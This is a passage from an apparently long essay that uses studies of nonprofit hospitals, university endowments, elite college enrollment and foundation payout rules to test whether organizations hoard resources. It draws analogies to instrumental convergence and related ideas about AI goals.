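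It's unclear whether shrinking slowly harms patients. Some delay may be sensible, because much of a ward's cost can't be recovered by closing it. But Hansmann and colleagues cite research linking more beds per patient to longer stays and higher costs. Elderly heart attack patients were also more likely to die in areas with a lot of spare capacity, perhaps because each hospital there treated fewer cases and had less practice.

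### Which hospitals shrank

National totals are a poor test of the argument, because nonprofits were more common in places that already had too many beds. Hansmann and colleagues instead compared zip codes within the same metropolitan area between 1985 and 1994. For each of 12,753 zip codes, they estimated how many hospital beds served the residents, giving more weight to nearby hospitals. They used enrollment in Medicare, the federal insurance program for the elderly, as a stand-in for demand, and estimated how much each type of hospital cut its beds when the local elderly population fell.

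| Type of hospital | Change in beds, 1985–1994 | Cut in beds for each 1% fall in elderly population | Hospitals that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | −21.4% | 0.146% | 22% |
| Public | −29.6% | 0.110% | 13% |
| Religious nonprofit | −32.5% | 0.109% | 8% |
| Secular nonprofit | −20.0% | 0.043% | 11% |

All four types of hospital responded weakly. If the elderly population fell by 10%, for-profits cut about 1.5% of their beds and secular nonprofits cut about 0.4%. Still, the gap between secular nonprofits and the other three types is much larger than the margin of error.

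For-profits also shrank much faster when population fell in markets dominated by a few hospitals, while secular nonprofits shrank no faster there than elsewhere. A hospital with a large market share keeps more of the gain from removing spare beds. Hansmann and colleagues suggest that secular nonprofits may pass up this gain because they value size and survival more than profit. That would be goal displacement, though a hospital that wanted to treat as many people as possible might also pass up the gain.

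They also found that nonprofits responded to falling population mostly by removing beds rather than closing, which they attribute to managers' reluctance to shut down. This part of the argument is less convincing, since for-profits responded the same way. But over the whole period, for-profits closed about twice as often as secular nonprofits.

### An overseer with other uses for the money

Hansmann and colleagues think religious nonprofit hospitals shrink more readily than other nonprofit hospitals, and so trap less capital, because a church acts somewhat like an owner. The church has a good deal of control over the hospital, benefits when it saves money, and has other things to spend the money on.

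Governments are in a similar position with public hospitals. In 1966, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, began paying for care that public hospitals had often given away. Governments then had less reason to run hospitals, and they had many other demands on their budgets. Between 1971 and 1992, the public share of hospital beds fell from about 31% to 24%. Nonprofits had also been giving away care, but their share rose from 63% to 64%.

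Churches rarely closed their hospitals and more often transferred them to other owners. Between 1985 and 1994, 65 religious hospitals changed ownership type, and 56 of those became secular nonprofits. Part of the large fall in religious beds therefore came from these transfers rather than from closures.

The evidence for the church effect is weaker than the main estimates suggest. Hansmann and colleagues looked separately at beds that hospitals added or removed without opening, closing, merging or changing owner. Here, a 1% fall in population led religious hospitals to cut 0.087% of their beds and secular nonprofits to cut almost the same share, 0.079%. For-profits cut 0.145%. Nonprofits therefore probably shrink more slowly than for-profits, but it is less certain that a church makes much difference.

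If the church effect is real, it suggests that an agent's reluctance to give up resources depends on how broad its goals are. Once beds stop being useful, a hospital whose only goal is hospital care has no better use for the money, whereas a church can spend it on a school.

It is easier to check whether nonprofit hospitals face less threat of takeover. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, studied American hospitals from 2001 to 2018. Hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and similar nonprofits were about 2 percentage points less likely to be acquired. Among financially struggling hospitals, nonprofits were half as likely as for-profits to be acquired. They were also less likely to close.

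Takeovers did little to keep nonprofit hospitals to their missions, since those that provided poor care or little charity care were no more likely to be acquired than others. Pay didn't help either. Chief executives earned more when their hospitals made more money, but not when the hospitals provided better care or more charity care.

Nonprofit hospitals are also hard to take over because many states require the attorney general or a court to approve the acquisition, to protect the hospital's charitable assets. Lewellen and colleagues estimate that state oversight accounts for more than half of the difference in takeover rates. Omohundro recommended legal enforcement as a check on harmful drives, but here it also contributes to entrenchment. Strict approval rules led some struggling nonprofits to close when another hospital might have taken them over.

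Nonprofit hospitals do shrink when they run out of money. Katharina Lewellen, Giorgo Sertsios and Jiadi Xu studied counties where immigration had increased the number of uninsured patients. They found that each 1% of population growth from immigration reduced the number of hospital beds by 2.17% over ten years, according to Tuck School of Business' *How Population Growth Is Straining America’s Hospital System*. Public hospitals tended to expand and for-profits held steady, while nonprofits were the most likely to shrink, merge or close.

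This fits the idea of trapped capital, since managers can keep beds open only while they have money to pay for them. It fits less well with the idea that nonprofits are determined to gather resources, because they generally didn't raise more donations or borrow much more to make up for thinner margins. Instead, they cut back on equipment and buildings.

### Why a stock market loss is a good test

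When demand falls, any hospital has a reason to change what it does, whether or not it seeks profit. A stock market loss is different because it is a lump sum, which stays the same whatever the hospital charges and whoever it treats.

Suppose that a hospital has no competitors, that each patient costs it 20, and that 100 − p patients come each year if it charges p. Its yearly profit is then:

(p − 20)(100 − p)

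The hospital earns its highest profit, 1,600, at a price of 60. If it already charges 60 and loses 300 on the stock market, it can't recover any of the loss by changing its price, because every other price earns less. A hospital that charged only 40 for its patients' sake, and earned 1,200, could recover the same loss within a year by raising its price to 50, which earns 1,500.

So if a hospital raises its price after a lump-sum loss, it probably wasn't maximizing profit before. Likewise, a hospital that closes a money-losing clinic after a bad year on the stock market could have saved that money earlier, so it must have had a reason other than profit to keep the clinic open. The test isn't perfect, because a profit-seeker might also cut back if it relied on its savings to pay for investment, or if the loss finally pushed it to deal with waste.

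The reverse doesn't follow. A hospital that changes nothing may have saved for this kind of emergency, or may have responded in a way that nobody measured. A hospital that already charges insured patients as much as it can in order to treat the poor would also leave its prices alone, because raising them wouldn't bring in more money. It would have to cut its charitable work instead.

### The crash of 2008

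In *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017) used the crash to run this test on American nonprofit hospitals. For each hospital, they took the change in net assets in 2008, excluding operating profit or loss, and divided it by yearly operating costs.

Hospitals had invested differently, so their losses varied widely. Among hospitals outside any system, a quarter lost at least 7.9% of their investments and another quarter gained at least 0.5%. The losses had no meaningful relationship to local unemployment, which makes the crash a fairly good natural experiment. Dranove and colleagues compared how hospitals with larger and smaller losses changed between 2003–2007 and 2009–2011.

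The average hospital did not raise its prices. At hospitals outside any system, a loss equal to 1% of operating costs was associated with a price increase of 0.108%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even if the increase were real, it would take almost 16 years to make up the loss.

Hospitals with the most market power seem to have responded differently, by raising prices. Dranove and colleagues looked separately at nationally ranked hospitals and the main teaching hospitals of medical schools, which insurers especially want in their plans. At these hospitals, a loss of 1% of operating costs led to prices about 0.74% above trend, enough to recover the loss in 2.3 years.

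Prices were "above trend" because the top hospitals that would later lose the most had been lowering their prices relative to the others before 2008, while their investments were doing well, and stopped after the crash. The effect disappears without the adjustment for this trend, and even with it the estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A second measure of market power, based on which hospitals local people thought best, gave no significant result.

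If the effect is real, these hospitals had market power they weren't fully using, and they used more of it when they needed money. One would expect this from an agent that valued power only as a means. But they make up less than 10% of hospitals.

Dranove and colleagues found that a hospital with an average loss cut back on services that lose money. It reduced the share it offered of three such services (trauma care, emergency psychiatric care, and drug and alcohol treatment) by two percentage points. It did not detectably change its offering of three profitable services, such as heart surgery. In the 15 states with usable data, hospitals with larger losses did not reduce the amount of care they gave without being paid.

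These cuts suggest that savings had been helping to pay for work that a for-profit hospital would not have done, which supports the view that nonprofits want money at least partly for their missions. That view does not fit easily with Capps, Carlton and David's finding that California nonprofits did not add unprofitable services when they gained market power. Perhaps hospitals use their savings to keep such services going but rarely use extra income to start new ones.

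The hospitals' choice of cuts is less reassuring about their priorities, because they seem to have protected their ordinary business and cut some of their most charitable work. Hospitals with larger losses didn't reduce the cost of treating each patient, though universities did cut staff after the same crash. However, closing a service that loses money is also one of the quickest ways to save money.

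Hospitals also didn't rush to rebuild their savings. At the rate that Dranove and colleagues observed, they would need nearly 35 years to make up the losses, though as few as eight years is within the margin of error. If nonprofits had a strong drive to accumulate, they would probably have tried harder to recover the money.

The statistical evidence for all of this is rather thin. Dranove and colleagues tested several outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. After they adjust for this, only the cut in unprofitable services remains significant, and a joint test of all the outcomes finds no significant response by the average hospital. They say their evidence is mixed on whether nonprofits behave differently from for-profits.

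### What savings do for patients

A nonprofit's spare money may save patients, though so far it has mostly seemed to let the nonprofit avoid change. *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to patients in California when hospitals had trouble borrowing during the financial crisis.

Some hospitals happened to have a lot of long-term debt due in 2008, just when new loans became expensive. Gao and colleagues compared hospitals that had more than 20% of their long-term debt due that year with hospitals of similar size and indebtedness that had less due. Their main sample covers 7.1 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2010, at 125 nonprofits and 52 for-profits.

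Deaths rose at the for-profits under pressure but not at the nonprofits. The difference was 0.4 percentage points, which is large when only 2.3% of patients die in the hospital on average. Among patients who came through the emergency room, and so had little choice of hospital, the difference was about 0.8 points. At for-profits, patients with public insurance and those with the most dangerous conditions suffered most.

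Gao and colleagues found the same contrast in two other settings. Deaths rose only at for-profits when a fall in the value of hospitals' real estate made borrowing harder, and fell only at for-profits when a credit rating agency's 2013 rule change made borrowing easier. Church-owned hospitals don't explain the main result, so religious oversight probably isn't what protected patients.

Whether deaths rose seems to have depended on how much cash a hospital had. They rose at nonprofits with little cash, but not at hospitals of either type with plenty. Before the crisis, nonprofits held more cash than for-profits, by about 2.2% of total assets. Donors did not give more to nonprofits under pressure than to other nonprofits.

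This is good evidence that cash is useful for different goals (Thorstad's Goal Realization), because it protected patients at both nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. It is weaker evidence that nonprofits try to accumulate cash (Goal Pursuit), because the nondistribution constraint may make them hold more of it whether they want to or not. Gao and colleagues call the result "coerced precautionary savings."

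How nonprofits spent the cash is better evidence of their motives. They kept up spending on doctors, nurses and medical equipment, while for-profits cut it. They did not protect spending on other staff in the same way. In a later summary, Gao and colleagues add that nonprofits maintained care even when this made them less profitable. We should expect roughly this behavior from an organization that values money for what it can do for patients.

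Savings are better evidence for instrumental convergence than empty beds are, because cash is useful in many situations, while a spare bed helps only if more patients arrive. An agent that wanted power as a means to other goals would prefer to hold cash and might well sell the beds to get it, so keeping unneeded beds looks more like inertia.

Nonprofit hospitals don't always protect care better than for-profits. Kimberly Cornaggia, Xuelin Li and Zihan Ye studied the spread of insurance plans that make patients pay thousands of dollars before coverage begins. Patients on these plans put off treatment when their incomes fall, which makes hospitals' revenue less predictable. They report in ECGI's *High deductible health plans are making healthcare cyclical* that hospitals responded by cutting staff, investment and unpaid care, and that nonprofits cut more than for-profits. The abstract of their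 working paper, *Hedging or Healing*, adds that deaths from COVID-19 were higher in counties where these plans were more common and nonprofits dominated.

Hospitals made these cuts to prepare for bad years as well as in response to them. A nonprofit that turns away poor patients now to be safer later may be protecting its future patients or just itself. Cornaggia and her co-authors think the difference between nonprofits and for-profits comes from their circumstances rather than their goals. For-profits more often belong to large chains, which can move money from a region that is doing well to one that isn't. If they are right, nonprofits have a reason to join large systems for their patients' sake, even though mergers often raise prices.

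## Universities that keep endowments and limit places

Cash helped nonprofit hospitals protect their patients when loans became expensive, but many American universities hold much more than a cash reserve. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues report in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2010) that the endowments of universities that grant doctorates grew from $31 billion in 1986 to $370 billion in 2008, then fell to $273 billion in the crash. Over the period, the average endowment grew by 8.7% a year and the average university budget by 6.4%.

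A few of the richest universities have also barely increased enrollment, though far more people now apply. Both practices are puzzling in organizations whose mission is education and research.

### How an endowment pays out

An endowment is a fund that a university invests to support its work now and in the future. Donors require universities to keep some of this money forever. The rest, called quasi-endowment, is money the university has chosen to save and is free to spend. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, cites a survey in which quasi-endowment made up 34% of the average university's endowment in 1985. He points out that every dollar a university adds to its endowment is a dollar it could have spent on current research and teaching or used to lower tuition.

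No law tells universities how much of their endowments to spend, although private foundations have to pay out about 5% a year. Nearly all universities set themselves a rule instead. A typical rule is to spend 5% of the endowment's average value over the last three years. Brown and colleagues give the example of an endowment that was worth $70 million and then $80 million in the two years before this table begins:

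| Year | Value at start of year | Three-year average | Payout | Payout rate (share of current value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | $80 million | $4.0 million | 4.4% |
| 2 | $100 million | $90 million | $4.5 million | 4.5% |
| 3 | $80 million | $90 million | $4.5 million | 5.6% |
| 4 | $80 million | $86.7 million | $4.3 million | 5.4% |

The endowment loses a fifth of its value in year 2, but the university still receives $4.5 million in year 3 and only about 4% less in year 4. The payout rate rises after the loss because the payout is still partly based on the good years.

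### Why universities might want one

Economists have offered two main justifications for endowments. In 1974 James Tobin argued that trustees who want to treat all generations of students equally should spend only what the fund can sustain forever, which gives the university a steady income. Fischer Black and Robert Merton saw an endowment more as insurance, which a university can draw on when its other income falls.

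The money is a means under both justifications, but they predict different behavior. A university that wants a smooth income should adjust its spending slowly, and by as much after a gain as after a loss of the same size. A university that wants insurance should spend more of its endowment when, for example, the government cuts its grants.

Hansmann doubts that either justification explains what universities do. Future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them transfers money from a poorer generation to a richer one. A better argument is that endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation while incomes had grown by about 2%, so a dollar might do more good later. But research and teaching also bring benefits over decades, so this argument works only if stocks and bonds yield more than they do.

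Hansmann calculated that, as insurance, Yale's endowment could have replaced all of its federal funding for about twenty years, or for eight if it spent only the unrestricted part. Yet in the 1970s, when its budget stopped growing after two decades of expansion, Yale spent an average of only 2.2% of the endowment a year after subtracting new gifts, though it put its long-run return at 4.5%. Hansmann doesn't treat this as conclusive, because the endowment was losing value at the time and Yale may have been reluctant to sell investments. He also notes that the usual payout rules work against insurance, since they make the teaching budget absorb the endowment's losses, when the endowment should absorb the budget's.

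Universities may also want money that makes them independent. This justification is the closest to Bostrom's goal-content integrity, the idea that an agent will protect its present goals from interference. Between 1700 and 1800, Harvard got 55% of its income from the Massachusetts legislature, which expected a say in its religious policy. When public funding ended in the early nineteenth century, Harvard and Yale raised endowments from private donors, and by the 1840s these provided more than 40% of their income. The money freed them from politicians, but it gave Boston's business elite a strong influence over Harvard.

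Later history fits this explanation less well. We would expect a university that feared political interference to save more as it came to rely on the government again. After the Second World War, Yale's federal income grew while its endowment shrank relative to its budget for three decades.

Hansmann suspects that the people in charge have come to value the fund for itself, and writes that maintaining an endowment is "often viewed as an objective in its own right". Most trustees come from business, and they find it easier to judge an investment portfolio than the quality of research. The size of the endowment gives them a clear score to compare with other universities'. His main evidence is that universities rarely ask whether a dollar would earn more in the endowment or in a new building, which is an obvious question for anyone who wants the money as a means to something else.

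This would be goal displacement, but Hansmann did not test it systematically. He concluded that universities had given surprisingly little thought to what their endowments were for, and he couldn't say whether the endowments were too big or too small.

### What universities do after a loss

Brown and colleagues ran a more systematic test on about 200 doctoral universities, using data from 1987 to 2009 (from 1993 for payouts). They measured each year's investment gain or loss as a share of the university's budget. For example, a university with an endowment twice the size of its budget loses the equivalent of 10% of its budget if its investments fall by 5%. They compared public universities with other public universities in the same state and year, and private universities with private ones.

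After a loss worth 10% of the budget, a university's payout rate was 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points lower than otherwise expected, but it hardly changed after a gain of the same size. For 69 universities, Brown and colleagues could also compare payouts with each university's own rule. A loss worth 10% of the budget led these universities to pay out about half a percentage point less than their rule implied, roughly a tenth of a typical payout, but they kept to the rule after gains.

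A university can cut its payout below what its rule gives while its payout rate rises. In the example above, the rule gives a payout rate of 5.6% in year 3. If the university paid out only 5.2%, the rate would still be higher than the year before, but it would have protected its endowment at the expense of its budget.

This behavior fits neither justification. A university that wanted a steady income would follow its payout rule after losses as well as gains, and one that wanted insurance would pay out more in bad times. Brown and colleagues also found no consistent sign that universities drew on their endowments when government funding fell. State laws used to bar universities from spending a gift that had fallen below its original value, but accounting for these laws barely changed the results.

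Brown and colleagues call this behavior "endowment hoarding." Presidents sit on the investment committee at more than two-thirds of universities, and their pay tends to rise with the endowment, so they might be especially keen not to leave behind a smaller fund than they inherited. Brown and colleagues therefore looked for hoarding in the 12% of cases in which the endowment was within 10% of its value when the president took office. In these cases, a loss worth 10% of the budget reduced the payout rate by 0.46 percentage points. In the other cases, losses had no significant effect.

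A university's mission doesn't change when its endowment falls back to the level its president inherited, so this finding points to managers' interests more than to instrumental convergence. The result held when Brown and colleagues controlled for how much the endowment had grown under the president and how long the president had served, which addresses the objection that a university whose endowment hasn't grown for years has good reason to worry.

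Universities also cut staff. A loss worth 10% of the budget reduced the number of tenure-system faculty (professors who have tenure or can earn it) by 2.9% that year and by a further 6.1% the next, compared with similar universities. In the first year, universities cut support staff such as secretaries by 6.5% and maintenance workers by 4.3%. They did not detectably cut administrators. This looks like decision-makers protecting themselves, though a financial crisis may also give administrators more to do.

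The staff cuts are surprisingly large. At a payout rate of 5%, a one-time loss worth 10% of the budget reduces yearly income by only about 0.5% of the budget, so it is hard to see why a university would lose 9% of its professors as a result. Some universities may have overreacted. Others may have had further financial problems at the same time as large investment losses, in which case the estimates exaggerate the effect of those losses.

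### A larger sample and a different answer

Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, studied a broader range of institutions and found no hoarding. Their data covered 778 universities and colleges, but gaps in the records left 557 for the main estimates. Unexpected changes in an endowment's value had no significant effect on payouts in the same year, but they did in the following year. An unexpected 10% rise then increased payouts by about 13%, and an unexpected 10% fall reduced them by almost exactly as much.

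The two studies define a shock differently. Brown and colleagues counted every positive return as a positive shock and every negative return as a negative one. Rosen and Sappington object that a university with all its money in a savings certificate paying 3% would have a positive shock every year, even though the return was expected. Since investments usually make money, the negative shocks came almost entirely from the crashes of 2001–2002 and 2008–2009, while the positive ones mixed ordinary years with excellent ones. Comparing crashes with mostly ordinary years could easily make universities seem to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

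Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its values in the previous two years, and treated the difference between the predicted and actual values as the shock. This is closer to the usual meaning of "shock", but the difference can also reflect large gifts. Because universities work hard to attract those gifts, investment returns are a cleaner natural experiment.

The samples also differ. Only about a quarter of the institutions in Rosen and Sappington's data grant doctorates, and the typical endowment was about half the size of those that Brown and colleagues studied. This seems to matter, because when Rosen and Sappington applied the earlier definition of a shock to their own sample, the difference between gains and losses was no longer statistically significant. If universities responded equally to both, a difference at least that large would appear about 24% of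 the time.

Rosen and Sappington conclude that anyone who accuses universities of hoarding now has the burden of proof. That seems a little strong given how imprecise their estimates are. Their 13% figure could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 26%. It is also hard to reconcile with the usual payout rule, because a 10% rise in one year's value raises a three-year average by only about 3%. And they didn't test the most striking earlier finding, that presidents protect the endowments they inherited.

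Cutting payouts after losses is therefore probably not a general habit of American universities, but some research universities may well do it when a president's record is at stake. Neither study tests Hansmann's larger complaint about the rules themselves. A university that faithfully follows a rule designed to preserve its endowment forever will treat gains and losses alike, but will never spend the endowment.

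### Why elite colleges stay small

Universities can use money to teach more students, but some of the richest have hardly done so. Blair and Smetters (2021), in *Why Don’t Elite Colleges Expand Supply?*, report that Yale enrolled 1,346 first-year students in 1979 and 1,360 in 2015, while applications rose from 9,331 to 30,932. Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale together increased enrollment by only 7% between 1990 and 2015, while enrollment at the quarter of colleges whose students had the lowest test scores grew by 61%.

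Elite colleges used to expand. Before the Civil War, Harvard and Yale competed to be the largest college in the country, and between 1920 and 1970 Yale and Stanford both grew by more than 250%.

Blair and Smetters consider several innocent explanations for elite colleges' slow growth. Lack of space is unlikely, since these colleges have put up many new buildings and some have added whole campuses. They also found room for several hundred displaced students when Hurricane Katrina closed universities in New Orleans in 2005. A shortage of good applicants doesn't explain it, because in 2016 Stanford admitted only 13% of applicants with a perfect score on the SAT writing test, and even fewer of those with perfect scores in reading or math. A preference for being small also seems doubtful, because less selective colleges that were just as small in 1990 grew much faster.

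Their own explanation is that elite colleges compete for prestige, which depends on being more selective than other colleges. In the simplest version of their model, each college chooses its number of places, q, to maximize:

(P₀ − bq)q − cq + r[(1 − a)/(1 − a′) − 1]

- The first two terms are the college's profit. It can fill q places at a price of P₀ − bq, and each student costs c to teach.
- a is the college's admit rate, the share of applicants it accepts, and a′ is the average admit rate at its rivals. The last term is positive if the college rejects a larger share of applicants than its rivals do.
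- r is the value that the college places on prestige. Blair and Smetters set it equal to a weight, ρ, times (P₀ − c)²/2b, which is the largest total gain that the college could create for itself and its students.

Suppose that every college has 100 applicants, that each student costs 20 to teach, and that a college can fill q places at a price of 120 − q. Demand then rises, so that it can fill them at 140 − q. If all the colleges are alike, they offer the following numbers of places:

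| Weight on prestige (ρ) | Places before demand rises | Places after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 42 |
| 1 | 19 | 17 |

When demand rises, colleges that care little about prestige expand, as most American colleges have, while colleges that care a lot about it shrink. The response changes at a critical weight on prestige, which in this model is the weight that halves the number of places a college would otherwise offer. In the example, it is 0.75 before demand rises.

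A college that cared only about the ability of its own students would instead grow when demand rose. Blair and Smetters show that this concern makes the college smaller because it acts like a higher cost of teaching each student, much as caring about patients acted like a lower cost in Philipson and Posner's model of hospitals.

The contest is also wasteful. With a weight of 1, each college earns 1,545 before demand rises, compared with 2,500 if it offered 50 places. It gains no prestige in return, because its rivals have become equally selective. In this model, the colleges and the students they now reject would all do better if the colleges expanded together, whereas cooperation between hospitals tends to hurt patients. Blair and Smetters suggest letting elite colleges agree on minimum enrollments, which antitrust law currently forbids.

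The prediction that colleges shrink depends on an assumption about the value of prestige. In the model, r grows with (P₀ − c)², so higher demand makes prestige more valuable as well as places more profitable. Blair and Smetters chose this so that prestige wouldn't become unimportant merely because students would pay more. But if r stayed fixed in the example, colleges with a weight of 1 would expand from 19 places to 26. The model therefore explains falling admit rates only on the plausible assumption that colleges come to value prestige more as demand grows.

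### Fitting the model to four universities

Blair and Smetters also built a more realistic version, in which students decide where to apply, colleges decide whom to admit, and admitted students choose between their offers. Applying costs money, so students with little chance of admission may not apply. A college's prestige in this version depends on how its students' test scores compare with those at its rivals.

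They fitted this version to Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale for each year from 1990 to 2015. For each university, they chose what students would pay, how many might apply and how much the university valued prestige so that the model reproduced its actual tuition, admit rate and enrollment. Matching those three figures is therefore no evidence for the model. The model also tracked the number of applications and the rise in students' test scores fairly well, which is a better test.

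When Blair and Smetters removed prestige from the model and left everything else unchanged, enrollment grew much faster and test scores stopped rising. The admit rate rose to 50%, the highest value they allowed. Harvard probably wouldn't accept half its applicants if it stopped caring about its rank. Because they set the value of prestige to match the actual admit rate, anything else that keeps these universities small, such as a wish to know students personally, also counts as prestige. The model shows that competition for prestige could explain the pattern, but it probably overstates how much of the pattern is due to prestige.

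### Is prestige a means to the mission?

Blair and Smetters leave open why a college would value prestige, though they mention that it might help to build the endowment, improve rankings or flatter the staff. If prestige brings in money, it is an instrumental goal. Universities with quite different missions would have reason to want it, because a famous university can more easily attract donors, researchers and talented students.

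We can't tell from the model whether universities want prestige for itself or for what it will bring later, because either motive would lead a college to limit its places in the same way. We might distinguish the two motives by checking whether universities ever use their prestige to do more of what they exist to do.

In 2017 Yale increased its intake by about 200 students, or 15%, and its admission rate still fell from 6.8% to 6.7%. This suggests that it could have taught more students earlier without losing much prestige. At least one elite university recognized that staying small hurt its mission. Stanford's president, John Hennessy, wrote in 2007 that by rejecting so many gifted applicants the university was denying itself and society the benefit of their talent.

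Harvard or Stanford could reasonably reply that undergraduate teaching is only part of its mission, and that prestige brings in money for research that helps far more people than admitting a few hundred more students would. This defense works less well for liberal arts colleges, which do much less research. Enrollment at ten of the most highly ranked grew by only 14.7% between 1990 and 2015.

The answer also depends on whose students the mission covers, just as the effect of a hospital merger depends on whose patients the hospital values. Attracting a brilliant student or a generous donor who would otherwise have gone to Princeton helps Yale give its own students the best possible education, but it does little for a mission to educate the country, because it mostly moves that student or donor from one university to another.

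Prestige probably helps universities pursue their missions, and competition makes it risky for any one of them to give it up. But their behavior looks at least partly like goal displacement. An organization that wanted money and prestige only as means would look for ways to use them for education, yet over several decades these universities used surprisingly little of either to create places for undergraduates.

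### The endowment tax

The US government now takes a larger share of what the richest endowments earn. Under a 2017 law, some large private universities paid a 1.4% tax on their net investment income. Harvard University's *FAQs* explains that a 2025 law replaced this with rates of up to 8%, depending on endowment per student. For universities whose tax year ends in June, the new rates took effect on July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

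Only a few universities face the higher endowment tax rates of 4% or 8%. Insight Into Academia's *New Endowment Tax Could Reshape College Finances, Aid, and Access* cites a Forbes analysis that found at least 11 that would pay them. Previously, 56 institutions paid about $380 million in total. Yale's provost expects the tax to cost Yale about $300 million a year, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Endowment Tax Increase Will Have ‘Significant Impact’ on Yale Finances*. Granted AI's *The 8% Endowment Tax Is Already Cutting PhD Programs* puts Harvard's yearly bill at $368 million, about 0.7% of the $53.2 billion its endowment was worth in June 2024.

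Universities began to cut spending before the new endowment tax rates applied. Yale temporarily stopped hiring, gave smaller raises and postponed several construction projects. Clifton (2026) reports in *Trump’s New Endowment Tax Is Already Reshaping Higher Education* that budget cuts had spread across the Ivy League and elsewhere by January 2026. But Harvard, Yale and Stanford named the tax as only one of many reasons for their cuts, according to PBS's *college endowment tax is leading to hiring freezes*, and they were also losing federal research grants.

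These cuts are weak evidence of hoarding. After a temporary loss, a university can draw on its savings until its investments recover. But a permanent tax reduces what the endowment can provide every year, so even a university that cared only about its mission would eventually have to spend less, though it could use its savings to make the cuts gradually.

The tax may affect the number of places more directly. Because the rate depends on endowment per student, a university can lower it by enrolling more students. The Tax Policy Center warns in *The Endowment Tax Serves No Clear Purpose* that small changes in enrollment could greatly change what a university owes. An elite university that expands now may be partly protecting its endowment, so its expansion is weaker evidence of a commitment to education than Yale's was in 2017.

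## Foundations that last forever and foundations that close

A university that spent its endowment might lose professors and students to its rivals. Grantmaking foundations face less of this pressure because they have no customers and few competitors, and most don't raise money from the public. Their choice to keep or spend their endowments therefore shows their aims more clearly.

### The 5% rule

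Before 1969, no federal rule required American foundations to give anything away, according to The Grantsmanship Center's *A Half-Century of the Five Percent Rule*. Congress introduced a minimum payout in the Tax Reform Act of that year. The Capital Research Center, a think tank that studies philanthropy, notes the rate was initially 6%. Congress settled on 5% in 1976.

Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* traces the act to more than two decades of concern in Congress about foundations' finances and the use of foundations for personal benefit. The act therefore also restricted dealings between foundations and their donors, and limited how much of a company a foundation could own.

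The minimum applies to private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. Each must distribute about 5% of the average value of its investments every year. Grants and reasonable administrative costs both count toward this. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies explains that a foundation that distributes too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, rising to 100% if it doesn't make up the difference. A foundation that distributes more than the minimum can count the excess toward its minimum for up to five years afterward.

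Foundations can also meet the minimum by paying into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants. These accounts have no payout rule of their own, and *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle, 2021) points out that the money could even go back to the foundation. But foundations don't seem to use this loophole much. *Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) found that foundations gave nearly $3 billion to donor-advised funds between 2010 and 2020, compared with the nearly $65 billion they distributed to all causes in 2016 alone.

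Until 1981, a foundation that earned more in interest and dividends than the required minimum payout had to pay out all of that income. After Congress dropped this requirement, foundations gave less in the short run but more in the long run, according to an IRS analysis. We would expect this if saving helps a foundation give more later, but the stock market also rose a great deal in the 1980s and 1990s, which may explain part of the increase.

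### How much foundations spend

Most foundations may well pay out more than the required 5%, but most of the money belongs to foundations large enough to behave differently. ThinkAdvisor's *Smaller private foundations gave out much more than required in 2014* (2015) describes data on 769 foundations with less than $50 million each, a size range that covers 98% of American private foundations. The 769 consistently paid out significantly more than 5%, though the data came from a company that handles foundations' paperwork, and its clients may not be typical. Binfarè and Zimmerschied report that just over 1,000 foundations held 63% of all foundation assets in 2016.

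Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns* found that most surveyed foundations that gave a payout target aimed to pay out the legal minimum or slightly more. Only a quarter set their spending mainly by what their programs needed. Large foundations can keep growing while paying out at these rates. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How big foundations stay big* found that every large foundation in the group it charted had more money in 2014 than in 2010, although 2010 was soon after a crash and some had received new gifts.

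Galle used the death of a foundation's last living donor as a natural experiment, since the timing of a death is fairly random. After the death, payout rates fell by about 7% (for example, from 6% of assets to 5.6%) and reached the legal minimum within a few years. The ratio of administrative costs to grants rose by about 12%. Galle concludes that managers run foundations more for their own comfort and security once no living donor is monitoring them.

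Managers' interests are probably part of the explanation. But a donor may leave the foundation a large bequest, which lowers the payout rate until the staff find ways to spend it. Some of the rise in overhead may also come from smaller grants rather than higher costs. Neither point explains why foundations would stay at the minimum for years afterwards.

Other evidence suggests that foundations do treat money as a means. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that foundations spent a larger share of their assets when natural disasters struck their home states, especially if they had broad missions. A foundation that valued money for its own sake would have no reason to do this. The response to COVID-19 was less impressive. Galle notes that five foundations, out of many thousands, made major news in 2020 by announcing plans to spend more.

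### How many plan to last forever

Nearly all American foundations have been open-ended. Binfarè and Zimmerschied cite a 1989 study in which 98.1% had no scheduled closing date. A foundation without a closing date may not have decided to last forever. eJewishPhilanthropy's *Family Foundations Consider Their Options* describes a survey of nearly 1,100 family foundations, of which 12% planned to close and a quarter were undecided. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (2020) surveyed 150 philanthropic organizations in several parts of the world and found that 70% of the foundations were perpetual, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *More foundations are opting out of perpetuity*.

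Closing dates seem to be getting more popular. Alliance magazine reports that fewer than 10% of American family foundations have chosen a limited life, but nearly 20% of the newest have. Part of this difference may be a selection effect, because many older foundations that planned to close have already done so and can't be surveyed.

The law also favors foundations that last. Their investments are largely exempt from tax, so the public subsidy grows the longer they hold the money. Galle also counts about 15 states that penalize foundations for spending too fast. Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* says perpetuity became the default largely by historical accident, with some help from investment officers, tax lawyers and accountants. A founder who accepts the default may have no strong view about whether the foundation should survive.

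### What a closing date changes

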